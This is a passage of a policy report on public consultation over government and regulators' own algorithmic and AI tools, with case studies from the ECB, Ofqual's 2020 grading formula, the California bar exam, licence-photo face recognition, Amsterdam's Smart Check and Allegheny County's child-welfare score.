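The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, put draft guidelines on managing AI risk out for comment in November 2025 and issued guidelines in October 2026. Firms may take different approaches in proportion to their risks, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026).

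According to ECB Banking Supervision, its supervisors have also met banks in workshops where the banks explained how they use AI for credit risk and fraud detection. The workshops were useful to the supervisors, who could question the people who run the systems. Nothing in its account suggests that the banks could ask about the supervisors' use of Athena.

A regulator has a stronger reason to consult on rules for firms than on its own AI tools, because firms have to follow the rules and bear the costs. But a supervisory tool can also impose costs on a bank if it leads a supervisor to examine that bank more closely or demand more capital. The public has a stake in forecasting tools too, because people bear the consequences of a mistaken interest rate, and no bank can represent that stake for them.

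### Digital money as a comparison

Digital currencies are the clearest evidence that central banks can consult the public about the banks' own technology. The digital euro and the digital pound would be electronic central bank money that anyone could use for payments. Neither project depends on AI, but both raised questions about data, surveillance and control similar to those people raise about fraud scores.

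The ECB consulted on the digital euro from October 2020 to January 2021, before deciding whether to begin a formal investigation. It received 8,221 responses. Asked which feature mattered most, 43% chose privacy and 18% chose security. The respondents were not a representative sample of Europe, and almost half came from Germany. The ECB afterwards treated privacy as a central design requirement and planned an offline version in which only the payer and the recipient would know the details of a payment. It also said it would not decide whether to issue the currency until EU lawmakers had adopted the necessary legislation, a condition it repeated in October 2025.

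The Bank of England and the Treasury consulted on the digital pound between February and June 2023 and received more than 50,000 responses, roughly a thousand times as many as the discussion paper on AI in finance received. Many people feared that the state would watch what they bought or restrict how they spent their money, and that cash would disappear. In January 2024 the Bank and the Treasury promised that the government would introduce primary legislation before any launch, so Parliament would have to vote. The legislation would guarantee users' privacy and control over their money, and neither the Bank nor the government would have access to users' personal data or program how they could spend.

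These consultations did well on three of the four tests. They came before use, and both led to public commitments. Because the currencies need legislation, lawmakers could stop them even if the central banks wanted to go ahead. It is still unknown whether the limits will last. The commitments stood at the end of 2025, but neither currency was in circulation, so nobody had yet had a reason to break them.

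Questions about an inflation model are legitimate even though they would never attract 50,000 letters. A smaller format would suit them better, such as a call for technical comments with a plain summary.

### Do the reasons for silence hold up?

Central bankers most often point out that people still make the decisions. Vanderhulst's *Piero Cipollone believes that AI presents both potential and risks for economy* reports that Cipollone, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, said in July 2024 that judgement, responsibility and decisions should all remain human. The ECB's Governing Council does make the final decision on interest rates, and it has many sources besides the forest model, including other models and a survey of staff judgement.

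Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that a system that determines which risks economists regard as important can shape their reasoning without deciding anything, so the final step is the wrong place to look for accountability. Human oversight works only if the people involved can understand the output and reject it. Mustacchi wants the bank to record what a system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone overrode it and who took responsibility for using it.

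Such a record would show how much of the judgement people exercise themselves, like the logs of how often American officials depart from a tool's advice. Mustacchi does not ask for every model to be public. The record would serve parliamentary scrutiny as well as consultation. The ECB already answers to the European Parliament, which could ask for a summary each year.

Independence is a stronger reason not to consult. For central banks, unlike judges, the main threat to it is a government that wants cheaper borrowing before an election. Such a government may care which indicators a model uses, and a finance minister who dislikes rate rises could use a consultation to argue that wages should count for less. The EU treaties forbid the ECB from taking instructions from governments.

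Central banks do not have to follow the comments they receive, however, and they have consulted on much more sensitive matters. During the review of its monetary policy strategy that began in 2020, the ECB asked the public for its views on price stability and how the bank should pursue it. If asking the public about the goal of policy does not endanger independence, it is hard to see why asking about a forecasting tool would. Independence is still a good argument against giving outsiders a veto or reopening the choice of indicators before every meeting.

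Traders would pay a great deal to know what the ECB's model predicted the day before a rate decision, and the bank is right to keep that private. But it has published the method, including the technique, the types of indicator and a chart of the model's past forecasts. The Czech National Bank published its own version in April 2026 as *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation (2026)*, including a way to show which factors drive each forecast. Both banks evidently thought they could disclose this much safely. The version in daily use may differ from the published one, but the gap is narrow enough for a consultation to be based on the paper. The ECB could have opened one in 2023 by adding a deadline and an address for comments to its publication.

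The case for secrecy is stronger where the data are confidential. BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* stresses how sensitive central banks' data are. A supervisor could not let the public test Athena on real banks' files, but it could show them Athena's error rates on invented files.

The best argument for keeping quiet about a supervisory tool is that banks might game it. If a bank learned that a model gave heavy weight to one ratio, it could improve that ratio on the reporting date and take its risks elsewhere. A search tool such as Athena gives banks less to exploit than a score does, but a bank that knew how the software summarises documents could still tailor its reports to it.

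The Federal Reserve relied on this argument for years in its annual stress test, which uses statistical models to estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession. The results help set how much capital each bank must hold. The models are conventional, not machine learning, but they count as automated decision tools and come closer to a binding decision than anything in the table above. In December 2024 banking and business groups sued, claiming the Fed should have put the models through notice and comment. In October 2025 the Fed published detailed documentation of the models and invited comments on them. Fed governor Michael Barr voted against the proposals and warned they would weaken the test.

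The Fed did consult on its own decision software, but only after using stress test models for more than a decade and with a lawsuit pending. Banks had the most to gain from commenting because they wanted lower capital requirements. That makes Barr's worry serious, and it applies equally to any future AI score. A supervisor could reduce the risk by publishing the tool's purpose, data sources and record of mistakes while keeping the exact weights secret. Banks would then have enough information to challenge a bad tool, though less than the working copy that the English Court of Appeal thought fairness required in the dementia drugs case.

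## How have examining and licensing bodies consulted?

An examining or licensing body decides about one named person at a time, whereas a central bank's inflation model affects a whole economy. Its decision can keep someone out of a university or a profession, or off the road. These bodies have to keep some things secret, as bank supervisors do, because candidates would memorise published questions. They can still tell people how they write questions and award grades, and what they do with the photographs people give them.

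### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. It directed Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, to arrange calculated grades instead. For each subject, schools would submit the grade teachers thought each student would have achieved, and would rank the students. The exam boards would then adjust the grades statistically, since some schools were likely to be more generous than others.

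Ofqual consulted on the details of its exam grading arrangements from 15 to 29 April 2020. Its *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) reports 12,623 responses, including 4,325 from parents and 3,849 from teachers.

Of those who answered, 89% supported the aims of Ofqual's adjustment, such as giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved. Only 54% agreed that the fairest method would be to rely mainly on a school's past results, taking into account how well its students had done in earlier exams, and 33% disagreed. Ofqual also proposed to ignore whether a school's results had been rising or falling. Among schools and colleges, 64% agreed with this, compared with a third of parents.

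Many comments pointed to specific problems. Results at small schools swing widely from year to year, and new schools have few past results to use. Teachers at improving schools, many of them in poor areas, feared that the poor results of earlier classes would lower their own students' results. One awarding body supported the method but warned that a gap between teachers' estimates and the final results could lead to appeals, criticism and a loss of public confidence. A chain of schools proposed leaving a school's estimates unchanged if they were in line with its results in at least one of the previous three years.

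### How the formula worked

Ofqual's formula, the Direct Centre Performance model, first worked out how many students in a class could receive each grade. It started from the grades that the school's earlier students had achieved in the subject, usually over three years at A level, the exams that English students take at about 18. It then shifted that distribution up or down if the current students had better or worse earlier results than their predecessors. The exam board then assigned the grades in the order that teachers had ranked the students.

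Suppose a class has 20 students, and 10% of the school's past students got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. The class did slightly better in its earlier exams than those students did, so the formula moves five percentage points from D to A.

| Grade | Earlier students | After the shift | Grades available to the class | Teachers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 3 | 6 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 6 | 8 |
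| C | 40% | 40% | 8 | 5 |
| D | 20% | 15% | 3 | 1 |

The teachers expected the six highest-ranked students to get an A, but only three can, so the fourth, fifth and sixth get a B. Students 10 to 14 drop from a B to a C, and students 18 and 19 from a C to a D. Half the class gets a lower grade than the teachers estimated. The estimates have no effect, because in a class of this size only the ranking counts. The real process also adjusted grade boundaries nationally, which could move a few students up or down.

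The boards used teachers' estimates for classes of about five students or fewer, and gave the estimates some weight in classes of up to about 15. This addressed one of the respondents' complaints, although Ofqual had already recognised in its consultation document that schools without past results would need different treatment. The exception also helped private schools, which have more small classes. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

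Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The formula had lowered about 39% of the teachers' estimates, or roughly 280,000 grades. It had lowered about 3.5% of the estimates by two grades or more. After protests, the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August. Students then received their teachers' estimates, or kept the calculated grade if it was higher.

### What the 12,623 respondents could not see

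Ofqual had not chosen a grading formula, so it asked respondents about aims and principles. They could not have known that teachers' estimates would have no effect on grades in most classes, or how often the method would give a student the wrong grade. Some respondents asked how many years of results Ofqual would use, and whether it would look at each subject or the whole school.

In July the House of Commons Education Committee urged Ofqual to publish the model so that outsiders could examine it, but Ofqual published the details only on results day. It had tested the model on 2019 data to estimate its accuracy. The test made the model look more accurate than it was likely to be, because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and instead ranked students by their actual exam results.

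The English requirements to consult early and to give enough information conflict when the proposal is a formula. In April Ofqual could consult only on principles, and by July it was nearly too late to change the calculation. A short second consultation in June, with a worked example and the error rates, would have met both requirements. Ofqual had very little time, but it did hold a separate consultation on extra autumn exams.

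Ofqual consulted before it used the method, so the consultation passes the first test. It did not change the two most disputed parts of the method, since the final formula relied on past results and ignored whether a school was improving. It could not have stopped the adjustment, because the minister had already directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades, as far as possible, close to that of other years. Objections from schools and parents did lead Ofqual to drop its plan to exclude younger students who had entered exams early, but that happened before the consultation opened.

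The formula lasted four days, so the fourth test hardly applies. Many respondents had predicted what would go wrong. The consultation's main weakness was that Ofqual counted support for principles, which was easy to give, and had no later step for checking those warnings against real grades.

### Ofqual on AI marking

When the pandemic disrupted exams again in 2021, ministers promised to trust teachers rather than algorithms. Ofqual and the Department for Education then consulted on how teachers should award grades, and more than 100,000 people responded.

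Ofqual has been cautious about AI since then. Under its AI policy (Ofqual, 2024), exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, because Ofqual's rules require a human judgement. Ofqual reissued the policy in July 2026. Ofqual staff reported new research in the education magazine Tes and concluded that AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking", though they thought it promising for training markers and checking their work.

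These supporting uses could lead to capability creep. If an AI checker flags a marker's score as unusual, the marker may learn to give the score the checker would predict. A rule against AI as the sole marker would not cover this. Similarly, a human signature on an American agency's decision does not settle whether AI was the principal basis for it.

Ofqual has shown that it can consult before a technology arrives. Its rules did not limit how many on-screen exams boards could propose, so it consulted on how to regulate them. The consultation closed in March 2026. On-screen exams need not involve AI, but consulting this early would also work well for AI marking.

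### The California bar exam

In California nobody consulted the public. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, was running out of money for admissions and hoped to save some by letting candidates take its exam at home. The national body that supplied the multiple-choice questions did not allow this, so in August 2024 the State Bar hired the test-preparation company Kaplan to write new ones for February 2025. Kaplan had six months for work that can take the national body up to three years.

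The contract did not specify every topic the exam had to cover, and in October the staff found gaps. On 30 October they asked ACS Ventures, the company that measured how well the exam worked, to fill them. The State Bar then had only two days left to go back to the national questions.

ACS Ventures used ChatGPT to generate exam questions from prompts it wrote, according to the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, filed in April 2025. The company tidied the structure of the questions but left checks for legal accuracy and bias to the State Bar's reviewers. Of the 200 questions on the exam, 29 were produced this way, and 23 of those counted towards candidates' scores.

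The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) reports that two senior people in the admissions office had discussed AI with ACS Ventures as early as May 2024. Neither they nor their staff told the executive director, the board or the Committee of Bar Examiners, which is responsible for the exam's content. The auditor found that nobody now at the State Bar could identify who had decided to use AI.

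The state Supreme Court, which has to approve significant changes to the exam, did not know either. On 4 October 2024 the State Bar asked the court for permission to use new questions but mentioned only Kaplan's, although staff had asked ACS Ventures in late September to draft 14 questions for a trial. The judges would probably have listened to a proposal, since in an administrative order that October the court recommended that the State Bar look into new technologies, such as AI, that could make testing cheaper and more reliable.

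The public learned about the AI questions in late April 2025, about two months after some 4,200 people had taken the exam. In a statement quoted by GovTech, the court demanded to know "how and why AI was used".

### How the questions performed

After the exam, ACS Ventures identified questions with statistical problems, such as being too easy or too hard, or failing to separate strong candidates from weak ones. The California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026) compares the three sources of questions.

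| Source | Questions on the exam | With performance problems | Removed from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Ventures, using AI | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 17 (15%) |
| The State Bar's exam for first-year law students | 54 | 8 (15%) | 6 (11%) |

Weaker candidates were more likely than stronger ones to answer the six removed AI questions correctly. The AI questions may have looked better than they were, since 11 of the 29 were chosen because they had done well in the November trial. But the sample is small, and 14 of the questions were on criminal law and procedure, so the topic may explain part of the gap.

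The AI questions probably did little damage to any one candidate's score. Those that counted were slightly easier than the rest and almost as good at separating stronger candidates from weaker ones. Technical failures, including crashes and frozen screens, were a much larger problem and the main reason the court lowered the pass mark in May 2025. The California State Auditor found that the adjustments for technical and administrative problems raised the pass rate from about 36% to about 65%.

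The reviewers should have caught the bad questions, but panels of lawyers and law teachers, who read them without knowing where they came from, flagged only 17 of the 29 questions, from all sources, that the State Bar later removed. A single expert then reviewed questions from all seven subjects, whereas the national body uses two experts for each subject. He first reviewed 23 of the questions in a final check twelve days before the exam. The State Bar had already printed the papers, so it could not act on the six possible legal errors he found. ACS Ventures also took part in every stage. It set up the review panels, drafted questions and then judged how well the questions had performed.

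The State Bar could not have published its exam questions for comment, so a public consultation would not have caught a bad question about the Fourth Amendment. The State Bar could have published its plan, though, and law teachers would probably have objected to a single reviewer or to one company doing three jobs. People at a committee meeting asked for every new question to be tried out before the exam, but the State Bar had time to try out only 49.

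### From silence to notice

On 2 May 2025 the California Supreme Court ordered the State Bar to return to the national questions for the July exam. ABA Journal's *California Supreme Court orders return to Multistate Bar Examination* (2025) quotes the court's concern about "the previously undisclosed use of artificial intelligence". As in the Arkansas and scanner cases, the complaint was about the process, and the court did not forbid AI.

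Two state laws followed. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 253* (2025), requires the Committee of Bar Examiners to give notice if it uses AI to write or grade the exam. It sets no deadline for this notice, but it requires 18 months' notice of a new supplier of questions, two years' notice of a remote exam and 120 days' notice of changes that affect how candidates use the testing software.

The second law, described in GovBuddy's *AB 1651* (2026), was signed in August 2026. From January 2028, it requires the State Bar to disclose AI-generated exam content on its website 60 days before the exam, even if a person has revised the content. Neither law requires the State Bar to invite comments or answer them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1651 (Dixon)* (2026) records that nobody wrote in time to support or oppose the second bill. Candidates will know what to expect, but the State Bar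 will have little time to replace a set of questions if someone raises a good objection.

The disclosure law will also cover less of the exam than its supporters may expect. The State Bar told legislators that it would not know whether outside suppliers had used AI, so the bill's author limited the duty to content developed by the State Bar or at its explicit direction. California will use a new national exam from July 2028, according to California Courts' *California Supreme Court Approves Adoption of NextGen Uniform Bar Exam* (2026). If the national body drafts its questions with AI, the State Bar will not have to disclose it. The law will matter mainly for the California component, which the court wants ready by July 2029.

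The public's best opportunity to comment comes from two rules that were not designed as a consultation. In November 2025 the State Bar adopted a policy that requires its board to approve any use of AI in drafting bar exam questions. State law separately requires the board to take public comment on every agenda item, including those it will discuss in private. Anyone can therefore object before the board votes, and the board can refuse approval. But it does not have to answer the comments, and people need to notice the agenda in time.

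This makes board approval a real precondition, which the 2025 exam lacked, but it is only an internal policy that the board can drop. The board has also decided not to look further into what went wrong. In a letter to the court, the State Bar of California (2026) reported that it had ended its own investigation because the auditor's was thorough enough.

The State Bar of California readily consults the public on lawyers' use of AI. It took comments on proposed ethics rules in May 2026, then raised the threshold for breaches of confidentiality and scheduled another round of comments for August, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026). Like the State Bar, courts and central banks tend to consult on other people's use of AI before their own.

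### Driver-licence photographs

Unlike exam candidates, who know that their answers will be judged, American drivers gave their state a photograph simply to get a licence. State licensing agencies later ran face recognition on those photographs to catch people who held licences under several names. The software compares each new picture with the millions on file and lists the closest matches. It can also help identify a person seen on a security camera, and police began to ask for such searches.

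Driver licensing agencies could agree to share their records without consulting the public, because the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 lets them give personal information to any government agency that needs it for its work. This is capability creep, since new users gained access for a new purpose without any change to the software or any new photographs.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2016 that the FBI could request face searches of driver-licence photographs in 16 states. The FBI had requested more than 36,000 searches between August 2011 and December 2015. The auditors found that the Justice Department had published privacy impact assessments late, and that the FBI had not checked whether the state systems were accurate enough for its purposes. By June 2019 the FBI could request searches in 21 states, and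 it had still not made that check.

In July 2019, researchers at Georgetown University's law school released records showing that Utah and Vermont had run face searches for immigration officers. Some states had invited immigrants without legal status to apply for driving licences or permits, so those who applied were in a database that immigration officers could have searched.

A clear rule did not stop Vermont's licensing agency from using face recognition. State law already barred the agency from using biometric identification on applicants when it began running face recognition in 2012. It stopped in 2017 after the American Civil Liberties Union published records of the searches, and the state's attorney general later concluded that the programme had been illegal. In Washington State, legislators allowed face matching in 2012 on condition that the licensing agency released results only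 under a court order. Immigration officers still sent the agency their own subpoenas for searches, although it is unclear whether the agency ran any.

Several states passed limits after the 2019 disclosures.

| State | Year | Limit on face searches of licence photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 2020 | Police need a court order, with exceptions such as emergencies |
| Utah | 2021 | Only for felonies, violent crimes, threats to life and identifying people who are dead or incapacitated |
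| Maine | 2021 | Police may request a search only for serious crimes, with probable cause |
| Maryland | 2021 | Immigration agencies need a judge's warrant |

These laws came years after the searches began, so they fail the first test as a form of public involvement, though they did change how agencies could use the tool. A legislature can also stop a search programme altogether, which a comment period cannot. But the laws depend on somebody checking the search records, and in Vermont no outsider did so for five years.

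A licensing agency that had consulted on the original anti-fraud system could easily have also asked who else may search the photographs, and on whose authority. Drivers would have had views on that, even if few of them cared how the software measured a face. Police use of face recognition in public places raises further problems, because the people photographed there have not applied for a licence.

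### A nuclear regulator's plan

Most bodies that grant permits and licences have said little in public about using AI in their own reviews. The best-documented consultation is probably that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants. In July 2022 it published a draft five-year plan for its work on AI and took comments for 45 days. It published the final version in May 2023.

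The NRC's plan was mainly about AI that plant operators might ask the agency to approve. Only one of its five goals concerned the agency's own use of AI, and that goal was to find suitable projects. The public could therefore comment on the aim before any particular tool existed, much as Ofqual's respondents commented on aims. But the plan set no limit that anyone could later use to assess a tool for reviewing licence applications.

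No other federal rule currently fills the gap. The NRC reported no high-impact uses in its latest AI inventory, according to FedScoop, so the White House requirement to offer people a way to give feedback does not apply. That classification may be right as long as staff use AI only to search old documents. But a reactor application runs to thousands of pages, and an agency under pressure to review it faster has good reason to let software summarise it and then draft parts of the safety evaluation.

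People who live near a proposed reactor can ask for a hearing on the individual licence before the NRC grants it, a right that neither the bar candidates nor the English students had. If the NRC recorded how its staff had used AI in the review, opponents could challenge a particular summary or omission while the decision was still open, which would be more concrete than challenging a five-year plan.

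## What did consultation change in welfare, child protection and health?

People who apply for welfare and parents reported for neglect rarely get a hearing before software scores their case, so it matters whether anyone can object while officials are still designing the tool. Amsterdam and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, invited objections before launch. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, announced its AI pilot without a comment period.

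### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home, and payments may be late during an investigation. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Officials hoped the model would send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors. They forecast savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

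Smart Check combined 15 facts about an applicant, such as previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, into a risk score. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The developers chose a type of model that lets staff see how it calculated a score, and they left out gender and nationality.

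The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and advocates. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, city staff presented the model to the council in late 2021, explained the data and the bias tests, and took questions. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that processing personal data in this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

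The developers reduced the number of variables and removed some that could lead to discrimination, including age, but continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported the project because its members feared another scandal. Their fear was reasonable, since the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. But de Koning's explanation doesn't address the argument about proportion, which the city could have answered with evidence.

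### What the tests found

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers' mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

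How biased the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, calculated four for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
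| Share of flagged applicants who had nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. When two groups have different rates of real errors, a model generally cannot treat them equally on every measure. Suppose 10 of 100 applications in one group contain real errors, and 30 of 100 in another. A model that catches half of the bad applications and wrongly flags a fifth of the good ones will flag 5 bad and 18 good applications in the first group, and 15 bad and 14 good ones in the second. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but 78% of the flagged applications in the first group are good, compared with 48% in the second.

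The city decided to equalise the second measure in the table, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. That was a reasonable choice, but it was a judgement about fairness, which benefit recipients are as well placed to make as data scientists. The Participation Council had stopped taking part by the time the city ran its bias test in May 2022, so the city lost the chance to discuss the results with the people who had predicted them.

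The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases with real errors, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and did the reverse for the cases without errors. The gap between the nationalities almost disappeared, although the gap between parents and people without children grew. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

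The city ran a pilot with nearly 1,600 real applications between April and August 2023. An employee checked each flagged application before an investigation began, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It sent more people to investigators than the old method had, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to contain a real error.

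The training data was part of the reason. More than half of the past cases in it deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced false alarms but not necessarily removed the new bias.

The city gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is more convincing because they published the numbers behind it. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, so any comparison with caseworkers relies on cases from a different period, though this does not affect the gap between men and women.

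### Did the consultation or the test stop Smart Check?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. He said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias". By then the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

The city ended the project because the tool tested poorly. The Participation Council had asked it to stop 20 months earlier, but the city carried on. Even after the poor results, de Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, so they would almost certainly have continued if the results had been good. The critics influenced how Groot Wassink reacted to the test, because he expected other parties to attack him over any bias. A few weeks before the announcement, Hans de Zwart, a digital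 rights researcher who had advised the city, also recommended ending the project.

On the four tests, the consultation came more than a year before the first real use and changed the tool's variables. The Participation Council could not stop Smart Check because it only gave advice. The elected city council could have, but its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. The limits were not tested for long, since the tool was in use for only a few months.

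After ending Smart Check, the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The Participation Council, which had objected to Smart Check, ceased to exist in 2024, so it cannot review the next proposal.

### Does consulting on a fraud tool help fraudsters?

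Officials have a strong practical objection to consulting the public about tools like Smart Check, because the people who read the documents most closely may be those who want to cheat. An applicant with a copy of the model could enter false answers and adjust them until the score fell below the threshold. Honest applicants would have much less use for a copy. The risk is greatest when a tool relies on information that applicants supply and can easily change.

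Keeping everything secret has its own risks. From 2014 the Dutch government used a secret national system called SyRI to cross-reference people's data and pick out "unlikely citizen profiles". *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) reports that it did so despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation. Activists sued, and the government had to give up the whole system.

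A better reply to the objection is that an agency can consult representatives without publishing the model. Amsterdam's Participation Council heard what Smart Check was for, which variables it used and how staff had tested it for bias. Its members could see without the code that year of birth was a bad variable, and that a 3% fraud rate was a weak reason for scoring everyone. An agency could share more sensitive details, such as the threshold, in a closed meeting.

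Amsterdam later disclosed far more, listing the types of data in the public register and giving journalists the model and its code in response to a records request. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, and the staff returned the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The pilot was too short to show whether anyone exploited the disclosures. Some variables would have been hard to exploit anyway, because applicants cannot easily change their benefit history or the addresses the city has on file.

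Representatives cannot fully replace the public. Those who have promised confidentiality cannot ask other claimants what they think, and the agency may choose people who are unlikely to object. But this arrangement removes most of the risk of gaming, so an agency has little excuse for consulting nobody. The White House's 2024 memorandum had suggested the same compromise for tools that look for fraud.

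### Allegheny County's child-welfare score

Gaming is much less of a worry in Allegheny County, whose tool draws on official records that parents cannot edit. The county's hotline staff decide whether to investigate a report about a child, except for the most serious allegations, which state law requires the county to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each child a score from 1 to 20 based on more than 100 factors, from sources that include publicly funded mental health treatment and county jail bookings. Staff see the highest score in the household. The original version estimated how likely a court was to place the child in care within two years, and how likely someone was to report the family again if the county did not investigate.

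Allegheny County chose a research team for the project in 2014. Its Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes six meetings. At the first three, held early on, the county collected feedback from outside stakeholders and funders. It then held three open community meetings and invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. Scott Hollander, whose organisation KidsVoice represents children in the welfare system, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he thought officials had taken people's comments seriously. The county says the meetings influenced the project throughout, but its published answer gives no example of a change.

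The changes are easier to trace to the ethics review the county commissioned before launch. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) supported the tool provided that the county trained its staff, restricted access to the scores, monitored the results and paid for services to help the families identified. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the county then gave staff three hours of training, limited the scores to trained workers who needed them, and hired two outside evaluators. The county decided that consent and privacy were not a concern, because hotline staff could already see all the data.

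The county called the reviewers independent, but both belonged to the consortium that had won the contract, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Their approval is therefore weaker evidence than an outsider's would have been, though this does not make their arguments wrong, and several of their conditions were useful.

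The reviewers' comments on home visits had a mixed result. Staff had always had to visit a household with a child aged six or under before dismissing a report about it, and the reviewers pointed to evidence that these visits reduced racial disparities. When the county launched the tool, it lowered the age limit for compulsory visits to three and gave staff more freedom to order visits in other cases. A later Stanford University evaluation found that children aged four to six whose cases the county had dismissed were slightly more likely to be reported again.

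### What the score did, and what people wanted

The tool's first version labelled the highest scores "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors could override the label and often did. Between 2016 and 2018 the county investigated 61% of the reports with that label and 31% of those with low scores. The Stanford evaluation found no increase in the overall share of reports that the county investigated. It found a smaller gap between black and white children in the number of cases opened, partly because the county opened more cases for white children. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) also reports smaller racial differences, but attributes them to the tool together with changes in policy and practice, so it is uncertain how much the tool itself contributed.

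The ACLU criticised choices that the public meetings were unlikely to have covered. *The Devil is in the Details* argues that design decisions are also policy decisions. Its example is a threshold for selecting factors, which the developers had called "rather arbitrary". It could determine whether a family's mental health diagnoses or past eligibility for benefits affected its chance of an investigation. The ACLU also found that showing staff only the highest score in a household could have produced unequal results for black families, though it had to model this with data from before the launch.

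Logan Stapleton and colleagues asked the people affected what they wanted instead. For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), they held seven workshops with 35 people who had worked in the child-welfare system or been through it. The participants feared that predictive scores would repeat or worsen existing problems. They suggested using data to support families, and proposed solutions with little or no technology. A small group of people willing to attend workshops cannot speak for all parents. But the workshops addressed whether agencies should use such scores at all, a question the county's meetings about progress and timetables were not designed to settle.

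Caseworkers have raised more specific complaints. In a county survey, half of the hotline staff were confident that the tool could assess risk, and nearly three quarters occasionally saw a score that looked wrong. They disliked that it could not account for a family's improving situation. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with it, they blamed its emphasis on a family's history. This evidence suggests that the scores influence decisions less than critics fear, though the extreme scores that caseworkers notice matter most to families.

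### How the county's tool has changed

The county replaced the original version in December 2018, explaining that some of the data sources had proved unstable. Evaluations also suggested improvements. The new version no longer predicted further reports. By then, the county had lowered its published estimate of the original model's accuracy to 70%, on a scale where 50% is no better than chance, because a technical error had inflated the earlier figure.

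Civil rights complaints followed in autumn 2022, after lawyers at the US Justice Department had urged people to submit them, according to the Associated Press (2023). By April 2026 a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who allege that the county took their child because of their disabilities. Their lawyers say a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, reported the decision and noted that the lawsuit names only people as defendants.

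If the allegation is true, it matters for the fourth test. In 2019 the county said that investigators could not see the score, although it was considering whether to change that policy. Restricted access was one of the conditions the ethics reviewers had relied on.

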